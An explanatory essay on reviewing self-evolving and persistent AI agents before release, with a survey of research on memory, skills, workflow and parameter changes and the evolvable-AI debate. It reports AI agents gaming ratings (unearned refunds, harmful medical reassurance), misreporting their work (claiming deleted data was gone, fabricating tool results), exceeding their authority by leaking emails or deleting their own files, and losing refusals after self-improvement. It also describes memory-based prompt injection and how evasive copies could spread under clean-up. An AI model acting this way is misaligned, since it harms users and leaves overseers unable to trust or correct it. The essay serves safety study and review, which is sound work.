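# Reviewing self-evolving and persistent AI agents before release

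## Agents that keep memories and rewrite themselves

An AI agent uses an AI model in a loop to plan, use tools and act on the results. Most current agents run on a large language model whose parameters, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed after release, but the rest of the agent can change. Some agents write notes during one session and read them in the next. Others save a successful procedure as a small program and run it again for similar jobs. Some research systems even retrain the model on data from its own runs. Such agents may behave differently after a few months of use, even if their developers haven't updated them.

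Agents that change themselves are difficult to assess through ex ante review, which a system must pass before someone builds, releases or uses it. Testers examine one version, and other people rely on the result for as long as the system stays in use. Their reliance makes sense only if the deployed system is the same as the tested one. This is more or less true of a kettle, but for an agent that changes itself, it depends on which parts can change and what determines whether a change is accepted.

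### The loop and the software around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software combines the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. In that case, the software runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes its final message. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. The main product is often the code that the agent has written or edited on the user's machine, and the final message is then little more than a notice that the work is done.

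The software around the model is called the scaffold, or the harness in much of the technical literature. According to *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), it commonly holds the input interfaces, the memory, the registries of tools and skills, and the controllers that route work between steps. Even a plain agent carries state from turn to turn, because the earlier part of the conversation goes back into the prompt each time. A persistent agent also keeps memories, files or credentials from one session to the next, which makes it harder to review.

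### Four parts that can change

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that covers 683 papers, write the agent at step t as a bundle of four things:

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

Θ_t is the model's parameters and any add-on weights, M_t is memory and context, T_t is the tools and skills, and W_t is the workflow, which covers the order of steps and the division of work among several agents. Each has the subscript t because any of the four may differ at step t+1. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had earlier divided the agent in nearly the same way, into models, context, tools and architecture.

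The literature has examples of change in each part. Gao and colleagues describe the Self-Challenging Agent, in which a language model changes Θ by setting itself problems in code, solving them, and training on its successful solutions. They also describe Mem0, a memory system that changes M by extracting facts from recent dialogue and adding, merging or deleting entries. A new skill changes T. A tool supplier can also change T without any learning by the agent, since Bolin notes that outside tool servers can alter the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation. A workflow change might be a new rule that a certain kind of request no longer needs approval.

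The effect of a piece of information depends on where it ends up. Chen and colleagues follow one sentence, an instruction to choose the fastest option for a given user even if it costs more. On a web page, it is an unverified claim. In long-term memory it becomes that user's preference, in a skill it becomes a decision rule, and as a workflow policy it can steer many later tasks, including purchases. The wording never changes, so a screen for harmful text alone would find nothing at any stage. Memory, skills, workflows and parameters also differ in how easily people can inspect them. A person can read a memory entry or a skill file, but has no comparable way to read a lesson out of altered parameters.

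### One update, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to file the expenses for a business trip. In Chen and colleagues' notation, this request is the goal, g_t. The assistant observes its surroundings (here the receipts and the employer's claims portal) and works through the task, leaving a record of its actions, the trace τ_t. The portal then accepts the claim, which is the feedback, f_t.

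An agent without an update mechanism would stop there. In a self-evolving one, a proposal mechanism takes the trace and the feedback and generates a set of candidate changes, Δ_t. One candidate might be a memory of the user's cost centre. Another might be a skill that contains the whole procedure, and a third a rule to file all later claims without asking. A selection policy then picks one candidate, δ_t, or none. It weighs an estimate of how useful the change will be, û_t, against an authorisation condition, c_t, which stands for the evidence of safety and permission that the change needs. Last comes the commit:

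A_{t+1} = U(A_t, δ_t)

The operator U writes the change into the agent, or it can revise, ignore or quarantine the change. Next month, A_{t+1} handles the claim, starting from the saved skill.

Existing systems carry out these steps in different ways. The robot agents in *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) keep records during a task and review them once at the end. They then extend an existing skill or write a new one. Each skill consists of written guidance, reusable code and supporting records. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the agent checks a new skill before registering it, and a failed test can trigger a rewrite. Nous Research has released an assistant, *Hermes Agent*, which the company says creates skills from experience, improves them during use and builds up a model of its user across sessions.

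Suppose the user's manager had approved the trip by telephone, so the trace contains no approval step. The skill that the assistant distils from it will also lack that step, and the assistant will process every later claim without it. Nobody attacked the system, and each step looked reasonable. In Chen and colleagues' terms, û and c, success on one task is evidence that an update is useful, but not permission to use it more widely.

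*Skill-V* (2026) addresses a related problem, stored skills that don't fit the present task or whose limits are wrong. Its method compares each skill's stated conditions with what happens when the agent uses the skill, and revises the conditions when the two disagree. The agent achieved success rates of 95.3% on ALFWorld and 85.9% on WebShop, two test environments for interactive agents. These results are good evidence that a skill library can correct itself where failure is visible in the outcome. But the expenses skill would pass such a check, because the portal keeps accepting the claims.

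An agent can change its own update mechanism. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes altering a local rule, which can impair one skill, from altering the mechanism that revises rules, which can impair the capacity to notice or correct later errors. An assistant that loosened its own c_t would be a more serious case than one that learned a bad expenses routine, even if its next hundred actions looked the same.

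### Storing, adapting and evolving

Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent with memory. A stateful agent preserves memory, session context or files across turns. An adaptive agent also updates that state from experience. A self-evolving agent makes those updates inside its own loop or runtime, where they can change what it does later. For example, an expenses assistant that remembers a cost centre from its settings page is stateful. If the employer's engineers revise its instructions every quarter based on rejected claims, it is adaptive, with people in charge of each revision. If it writes and reuses its own skill for filing expenses, it is self-evolving. A system that only searches a fixed collection of documents falls outside the survey's core scope.

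Gao and colleagues define self-evolving agents more narrowly. The agent must learn from its own experience, the learning must lastingly change how it acts, and the system must have some means of exploring or starting to learn on its own initiative. The changes must also aim at better future performance. An assistant that only notes a preference in passing might not meet this definition, but Chen and colleagues would count it once the note influenced its later actions. Gao and colleagues add that evolution with no human intervention is still an aspiration, not the norm, so most existing systems are only partway there.

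The broader definition is more useful for review because a test result goes out of date when behaviour changes, regardless of the change's purpose or how much initiative the agent took. Here, a "self-evolving agent" is one whose own experience changes its memory, tools, workflow or parameters, and therefore its later behaviour. The term does not imply reproduction. AI systems that copy themselves with variation and undergo selection are a separate category, called "evolvable AI".

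### Continual Harness

Continual Harness, which Seth Karten and co-authors introduced in 2026, is useful to examine closely because it changes almost everything except the model. Its forerunner needed a human to edit the scaffold. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Joel Zhang, an independent developer and later one of Karten's co-authors, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue on a public stream. Zhang kept changing the scaffold during the first run, and the agent finished the game after 813 hours. A second run with the final, fixed scaffold took 406.5 hours, but it also used a newer preview of the model, so the time saved can't all be attributed to the scaffold.

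In the newer system, the agent does the editing while it plays. Karten's *Continual Harness* explains that the weights stay frozen while four other components can change: the system prompt, which holds the current strategy; a memory of facts and candidate rules; skills, which are short Python programs; and sub-agents for specialised jobs. The agent can edit its memory, skills and sub-agents during play. A separate model call, the Refiner, also rereads the raw record of the run at intervals and rewrites all four components without restarting the game. In terms of A_t, Θ is constant while M, T and W change.

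Karten's team first tried it on Pokémon Red and Emerald. It began with no memories or hand-made tools and reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-built scaffold. However, Pokémon is a doubtful test of learning. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash cleared several milestones in Pokémon Red because the model already knew the game from its training data, but never left the starting town in Pokémon Brown, a less familiar variant.

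The later experiment avoids most of that objection. It used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% and cost $774, while a comparison system based on Hermes scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. These are the team's own measurements from one run per game, and newer models have since scored far higher on the benchmark. For a reviewer, the more important result is that 62% of the actions Continual Harness executed came from saved skills. It entered each game without prior information, so those skills did not exist when the run began.

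The Hermes system could also save skills, but only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) stored a skill or a memory. Reviewers who looked only at features would have put the two systems in the same class. They would need a record of behaviour to see that the other system rewrote itself constantly and Hermes almost never did.

Karten concedes that misleading evidence can corrupt what the harness learns over a long run, and that the Refiner needs better ways to decide which parts of the record should become memory or skill. For ARC-AGI-3, the team graded its confidence in each memory from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). These grades help separate guesses from facts, but they do not indicate whether acting on a well-confirmed fact is permissible.

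*Prime Agent* (2026) adopts Continual Harness and separates entries that belong to one session from global ones that later sessions inherit. It records what triggered each edit, keeps old versions so that an operator can roll back, and prevents the agent from editing the base prompt. All of this would help an auditor. But its run records can also be used to train later models, so the scaffold can affect Θ. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies transferring an evolved scaffold to a new version of the model, together with a record of earlier problems and fixes. Testers may have examined the old model with that scaffold and the new model alone, but never the new model with that scaffold.

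### Where a review could fall

Researchers mostly assume that the system they test is the one that will be deployed. *EvoTER* (2026), a method by which robot agents learn skills from tool use, freezes the skill library before the final test so that the test tasks cannot influence it. This is sound experimental method, but it measures the agent at only one point in time. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) object that most reported gains from optimising agents come from a single round against a fixed benchmark, conditions that don't match deployment. The same objection applies to safety results, especially since Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe.

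There are five points at which someone could require a review. Naming a point does not mean that any law requires one there.

- Before building or training. There is nothing to test yet. A reviewer has a design, and can ask which of the four parts will be able to change and what will authorise a commit.
- Before internal deployment, when a developer starts to use the system inside its own organisation. From then on the agent can gather experience, and if that experience goes into the released product, later testers receive an agent with a history.
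- Before dissemination, which means making the agent, its model weights or its code available to others, including as open source. A developer can alter or switch off a service that it hosts. It has no such hold over copies on other people's machines, whose owners can also remove the checks on updates.
- Before public use. Testers can now examine the agent in the form that users will get, though probably with an empty memory. Each user's copy then collects its own memories and skills, so that one tested agent turns into many untested ones.
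- Before a later change, whether it comes from the developer, as when a new model goes under an old scaffold, or from the agent's own update loop.

The last of these reviews fits into the update loop as part of the condition c_t, which already precedes every commit. Chen and colleagues want a second check when the agent reuses what it has stored, because permission to keep a piece of information doesn't include permission to act on it. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs, however, 35% of Continual Harness's tool calls created or edited skills and memories, far too many for a committee to read one by one. Somebody has to decide beforehand which changes may go through without review. One way to do this is a predetermined change control plan, in which a regulator approves a list of future changes together with the first version.

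## How behaviour changes after an agent has been tested

Experiments suggest that the changes an agent makes to itself often alter its tested behaviour, so it matters that no committee could read them all. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution", which here means a loss of safe behaviour caused by an agent's own self-improvement, without an attacker. They ran safety tests on existing self-evolving systems before and after the systems improved at ordinary work such as programming. Task scores nearly always went up, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen a success.

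### Parameters

Absolute Zero, like the Self-Challenging Agent, trains a language model on coding problems that it sets itself. Shao and colleagues tested four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that Absolute Zero's developers had trained this way. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell in all four, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. On RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6% for the smaller of the two coding models and from 32.5% to 5.0% for the larger. The team also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, tested safety every ten steps, and saw it decline gradually.

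The self-generated training data contained only harmless coding problems and solutions, so a filter for harmful content would have caught nothing. When the team trained one of the models on its correct solutions by ordinary fine-tuning, its share of safe answers fell even further, to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. The team suspects that safety training is shallow and that pressure to perform better at tasks weakens it, but calls this experiment preliminary.

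SEAgent, which operates a computer and builds its own lessons from recent failures, also became less safe overall. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before its training and 55.3% after. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites, stayed at zero for social media, and fell for CAPTCHA tasks.

### Workflow

AFlow is a program that searches for the workflow that scores best on a set of tasks. Shao's team used it to optimise a coding agent that ran on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The tasks came from HumanEval, a collection of programming exercises. The agent began with a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of search, it wrote three answers independently and chose among them in a further step. Accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

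On RedCode-Gen, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate, meaning the share of requests for which the agent produced the harmful result, rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous, but the agent makes three attempts and the choosing step tended to select the more detailed answer, so one compliant answer can be enough to produce the harmful result. In one example, the step chose working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

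The team also gave the same model a memory of past HumanEval tasks. Its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and attack success rose from 53.1% to 75.0%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model was more susceptible to workflow changes than to memory, but the ranking depends on the measure. Attack success rose by 28.7 points with the new workflow and 21.9 with memory, while refusals fell by 30.7 points with the new workflow and 34.4 with memory. The workflow and memory tests also had different starting points. The model refused fewer than half of the malicious requests before it evolved, so a careful reviewer might have rejected it then.

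The update loop probably kept what had worked and dropped the condition that made it safe, as happened when the expenses skill lost its approval step. HumanEval contains no malicious requests, so a change that weakens an agent's refusal of them does not lower its score. "Choose the fullest answer" is a good rule when every request is harmless, as they all were during the search.

### Memory

Among the agents that started with high refusal rates, SE-Agent had the largest fall. SE-Agent is a coding agent that distils strategies from its earlier attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests before those rounds and 54.4% afterwards, with the distilled strategies in its prompt. Attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other 25% of cases after the three rounds, the agent neither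 refused nor succeeded.

This agent would have passed a test for refusals before release. The cause of the later drop in refusals is less certain, because the team compared an empty memory with a full one. Any long block of coding advice in the prompt might have had some of the same effect, regardless of the strategies it contained. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself brought refusals back up to 66.9%, which suggests the model had been giving its memories too much weight.

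For another experiment, on user feedback, the researchers wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Every case had a history of past actions with their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had earned better ratings than sending people to hospital, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models took the highly rated but harmful course in more than 60% of cases, while none did so without the history. Shao's team call this deployment-time reward hacking, meaning that the agent repeats what earned good ratings even where it fails the user.

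Another language model judged the answers, and human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 for any model. Researchers wrote the histories by hand, which is a bigger concern than the scoring. The experiment therefore measures how a model acts on a misleading record, but it can't show how often a working agent would compile one.

In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, Qwen2.5-72B played both the customers and the agent. The agent's behaviour stayed stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. The logs show that some time after round 50, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Its memory had kept the action and the score but not the judgement of whether the customer deserved the money.

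Under the scoring prompt that the researchers published with the simulation, the customer gives high marks only to a sales representative who lies about a product's faults. If the researchers also used this prompt for the refund run, the agent was learning from worse feedback than most real customers would give.

The team also tested whether two models would make up results when given 30 tasks that needed tools, with the tools broken. Each model made up results in three more tasks when it had a memory of earlier plans than when it didn't (22 against 19 for Qwen3-Coder, and 21 against 18 for GPT-4.1). With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

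### Tools and skills

The tool test used 25 pairs of jobs. The first job in each pair was harmless, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. The second was similar but had a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the saved tool was faulty. In other cases the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new job needed.

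A separate, hand-made example shows the second kind of failure. An agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where the remaining ages and postcodes could identify patients. The tool worked as intended, but the agent was wrong to reuse it in a setting with different rules.

These figures don't include a comparison with an agent that wrote new code for the second job. Such an agent might have made many of the same errors, so the whole 65.5% can't be attributed to reuse.

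The researchers also hid malicious code in 371 copies of public software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Strictly, this is an attack and not misevolution, but it works through the same process by which an agent gains new tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the projects, partly because the instructions told the agents to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code for reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash could often recognise a dangerous project, but rarely did so unprompted. It refused 2.70% of the projects under the original instructions and 68.5% when the team added an instruction to assess safety first.

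### The same tests on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 models available by the end of January 2026. The two teams share several members and used the same designs, so this study is more an extension of the first than an independent replication. In the table, the memory columns give the percentage of unsafe answers without and with memory. The last two columns give the percentage of unsafe outcomes when agents reused their own tools and when they encountered projects with hidden malicious code.

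| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Tool reuse | Malicious projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 24 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 40 | 86 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 44 | 94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 40 | 44 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 | 56 | 95 |
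| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 70 → 90 | 10 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 | 32 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 | 44 | 93 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 | 48 | 94 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 | 40 | 88 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 50 → 80 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 50 | 52 | 89 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 30 | 52 | 82 |

There were again 40 memory cases, with so few behind each figure that one answer moves it by ten points. The sales column is the hardest to interpret because most models gave many unsafe answers there even without memory. In customer service, adding memory took ten of the 11 models from almost no unsafe answers to 90% or 100%.

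Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had gone wrong in 23 of 40 cases in one run of the earlier study. A newer model can therefore lose this weakness, but not every newer model will. GPT-5 had gone wrong in 14 of 40 cases in that earlier run, and GPT-5.2 did so in 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also less safe with tools, reusing them unsafely in 40% of cases and accepting 86% of the malicious projects. A good result on memory therefore doesn't show that an agent's other changeable parts are safe.

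Liu and colleagues report that the tool figures were zero for every model before self-evolution. The zeros mean little, because the figures count a failure only when an agent reuses a stored tool or adopts an outside project, and an agent without those abilities can do neither. Safety reminders again had mixed effects. A reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate on malicious projects from 95% to 3% but barely changed Kimi K2's. In the memory test, a reminder removed all of GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but none in customer service.

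### A case where self-change did no harm

The same report includes an experiment that had the opposite result. It used OpenClaw, an open-source framework for persistent agents that can edit the text files containing their standing instructions. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents read and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. Some agents rewrote their instructions in response to what they read. The team then gave one rewritten file, from an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1, to four models and tested each on 30 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in web pages to make an agent act against its user.

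The attacks against Qwen3-32B succeeded 16 times out of 30 with the original file and 10 times with the rewritten one. The count fell from seven to four for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by one for each of the other two models. A drop of one is too small to mean much, but none of the four models became easier to attack.

What the agents had been reading seems to explain this result. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed safety awareness, and the agent had in effect copied warnings into its own instructions. A different set of posts might have had the opposite effect. The result doesn't contradict the memory cases, because this test measured resistance to planted instructions, while the memory cases measured whether agents gave bad advice or undeserved refunds. An agent's changes to itself can make it more or less safe, depending on what it encounters after release and which of its responses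 are rated well, neither of which is part of the tested version.

The starting instructions mattered too. Agents that began with strict security rules mostly kept their original file.

### Two weeks with persistent agents

These trials were all short, and most used benchmarks or simulated users. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. They ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent storage, an email account and access to a Discord server, and could edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

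Researchers found many failures. When a researcher who wasn't its owner asked an agent named Ash to protect a secret, Ash wiped its own email set-up. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server. Ash also gave a list of 124 emails to someone with no right to them. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number, but revealed the number when the same person asked for the whole email. Two agents that researchers had told to answer each other were still exchanging messages at least nine days later. A simple monitoring job left programs running on the owner's machine with no end date.

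The agents also resisted manipulation at times. One rejected more than 14 variations of a false claim to administrator powers. In another exchange, one agent warned another that a researcher seemed to be manipulating it, and the two agreed on a shared safety policy.

Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. They rightly argue that a single counterexample is enough to establish a weakness, and a developer who claims that an agent obeys only its owner has to explain the 124 emails. But the study had no control group, such as identical agents with their memory and instructions frozen, so it can't show how many of the failures came from changes after set-up. An agent could have given a stranger somebody else's email on its first day, before it had changed at all.

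The team also upgraded OpenClaw partway through the fortnight, and people prompted most of what the agents did. The study is therefore weak evidence about how persistent agents drift, though it is good evidence that they can fail in these ways under realistic conditions.

### Why a corrupted memory outlasts a session

One of the failures depended on memory. A researcher who didn't own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document. After later edits, Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

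When an ordinary session ends, the conversation drops out of the prompt, and a bad instruction usually goes with it. A memory file stays on disk, so a bad instruction saved there survives a restart. The software can load it into the next session, where the model may treat it as its own reliable record. If the agent has since built a skill or another memory on the bad entry, deleting the original may not undo its effects. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same kind of corruption can end up in an agent's tools or model parameters.

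In Ash's case, the agent's behaviour could change without any change to the stored link, because the new instructions were in the linked document. Someone checking the memory file for edits could have found one harmless-looking line.

Ash had saved the link to the constitution in memory, but its suspicion of an impostor stayed in one conversation. When a researcher posed as its owner in a channel where the two had already spoken, Ash noticed and refused. When the researcher tried again in a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange. It accepted the researcher as its owner and, when told to, deleted its own memory and instruction files.

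A persistent agent can delete information from its files and still have it in an open session. After a researcher complained about a breach of privacy, Ash removed names from its memory file and said that the record was gone, but the names were still in its current conversation. An investigator therefore has to check open sessions as well as files to find out what information the agent still has.

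## Which properties would trigger a review

No regulator could examine every agent as closely as the researchers examined Ash. A review scheme therefore needs a trigger, a rule for which agents must be reviewed. The best-known triggers depend on how much computation was used to train a model. Others would depend on whether an agent can evolve, or on how long it can act on its own. A useful trigger would cover the kinds of agent that became less safe in the experiments without covering most harmless software.

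### The four ingredients of evolution

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper defines evolvable AI as AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. This requires that the systems are copied (replication), the copies resemble their source (heredity), some copies differ from it (variation), and the differences affect how many copies each version leaves (selection).

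In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, the three authors distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives the paper's examples of breeding and ecosystems. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt breed better prompts for language models by repeated variation and selection. AFlow bred a better coding workflow in much the same way. The classic ecosystem is Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small self-copying programs competed in it for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. Their hosts then evolved resistance.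 Nobody had programmed either behaviour.

For regulators, the most important warning in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that any incomplete control of reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose, for example, that a million copies of an agent are running on other people's machines, and 100 of them have a change that hides them from a clean-up tool. The tool deletes 99% of the rest, leaving 9,999 ordinary copies and the 100 hidden ones. The survivors multiply a hundredfold and the tool runs again, leaving 9,999 ordinary copies and 10,000 hidden ones. After two clean-ups, the hidden version has gone from one copy in 10,000 to about half of them.

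This happens only if the copies can multiply without permission and pass on the change that hides them. Neither is true of an agent that runs solely on its developer's servers, where the developer starts every copy. The argument is therefore strongest for review before dissemination. The authors want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Taken literally, that would rule out publishing model weights, since anyone who has them can copy them.

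The four ingredients are too broad to serve as a trigger. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, points out that modern AI already meets the minimal conditions, because models can be copied, they vary, and people reuse the versions that perform well. A regulator who applied the ingredients this loosely would have to review almost every commercial model.

### Five properties, two agents

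In a July letter to the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) tried to make the idea more practical. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to determine whether the whole system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. In their summary, the question is whether the system can become a lineage, a line of versions that descend from one another. They use Continual Harness as an example of why this question is urgent. The assessment would cover at least five properties, which two invented agents can illustrate.

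The first agent is a housing association's chatbot. It answers tenants' questions from a fixed set of 200 documents and keeps no memory of past conversations. The second is the expenses assistant with one new ability. It publishes its skills in a library, and colleagues' assistants can download them.

The first property is autonomous replication or the creation of new instances. The expenses assistant never copies itself, but its skills spread from one assistant to the next, and Rana and Singh don't say whether that counts. It is also unclear whether the chatbot has this property, because the hosting software may start extra copies without anyone's approval when many tenants write at once.

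Exact copying matters less than it seems to. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) explains that a model that copies its own weight file replicates but can't evolve, because exact copies have no variation. He also built tiny models, with up to 1.2 million parameters, that can vary. Each writes out a program that trains its successor. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies and the other 17 had fatal errors. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, so that some errors would be harmless. A garbled word in one comment passed to all 20 offspring in the next generation. For now, he considers it technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching a successor.

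Hintze's point about exact copies applies only to the weights. If an agent also copied its memory and skill files and kept editing them, its scaffold would vary even though its model never changed.

Rana and Singh's second property, heritable persistence, covers prompts, memories, tools, code, policies and adapters (small sets of add-on weights). The expenses assistant clearly has it. On a literal reading the chatbot does too, because every copy starts with the same standing instructions, but the chatbot's experience never changes them. A sensible assessor would ask whether experience can change what persists. To answer that, the assessor has to find everything that persists, which may be stored in several formats. Liu and colleagues counted six in OpenClaw.

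Variation, the third property, can come from rewriting, fine-tuning, merging models, making tools or other self-modification. The expenses assistant varies whenever it writes a skill, and a new skill can take it beyond its intended job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a customer service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email, which its designers never intended. The chatbot doesn't change itself, but its developer might fine-tune the model every quarter. If changes made by people count, nearly all maintained software has this property.

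Selection pressure is the least useful property for telling agents apart. Rana and Singh count rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival and evasion as selection pressure. Even the chatbot is under market pressure, because the housing association will drop it if tenants dislike it. The pressure in the skill library is more specific. A skill that skips the manager's approval files claims faster, so it will spread if assistants prefer the fastest skill, even though no one decided to abolish approvals.

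Lin and colleagues use the term "Simpson's paradox of safety" for cases where each agent may be safe enough in isolation, but competition moves the population towards unsafe behaviour. Testing a single expenses assistant before release would not reveal this shift.

The last property is access to the environment through browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or institutional workflows. The expenses assistant submits claims, so it can move money. The chatbot only answers questions, but if housing officers start treating its answers as decisions, it has arguably become part of an institutional workflow.

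The chatbot has none of the five properties if they are read strictly, and all five if they are read loosely. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they don't say how many properties should trigger a review, whether some matter more than others, or how much of a property is enough. They list conditions for release, such as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment, but these don't determine which agents need assessing. The letter contains no data, so it can't show that agents with more of the properties cause more harm.

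Simply counting properties would probably give bad results. Hintze's tiny models have four of the five properties, since they replicate, inherit, vary and undergo selection, but they run in a sandbox without network access and do little except reproduce. Many of the agents that misevolved in Shao and colleagues' experiments could not replicate. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can change a population even if its members never reproduce. A skill library that kept useful entries and deleted the others might be a software equivalent.

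### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks *Evolvable AI* exaggerates how close the danger is. His argument began in an earlier paper with Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*, which argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent planners direct it, the less reason there is to expect selfish traits. Developers choose which AI systems to keep, and they mostly want helpful and obedient ones, so the process resembles the domestication of animals.

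Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, tests this against the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had described it as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is breeding, because an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores on two sets of coding tasks that people chose. He seems right about this example.

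The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which thousands of people copy and modify. Müller and his co-authors think this resembles ecology, because no single breeder is in charge. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs, which countless owners bred in different directions. He accepts that some people will breed models for bad purposes, but regards the result as human wrongdoing rather than blind evolution.

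Another disagreement is over whether breeding AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or meat yield, which did not help them escape, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry points out that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But they are weak evidence about an agent with a command line and a bank login, because a chess computer can only move pieces on a board and has no environmental access in Rana and Singh's sense.

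The biology of domestication is less reassuring than Boudry's comparison suggests. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication often makes organisms less fit for life in the wild, but that some establish themselves there anyway. Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, but he expects defenders to keep up with them, as they have with computer viruses.

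Boudry also thinks that a drive for self-preservation would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. *Evolvable AI* predicts that AI will evolve faster than organisms do, because it can pass on what it has learned and redesign itself deliberately. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model in which both mechanisms speed up adaptation, provided that learning is effective enough. Faster evolution makes Boudry's count of generations less reassuring, but it doesn't answer his main point, because an AI that adapts faster to a developer's benchmark is still being bred by the developer.

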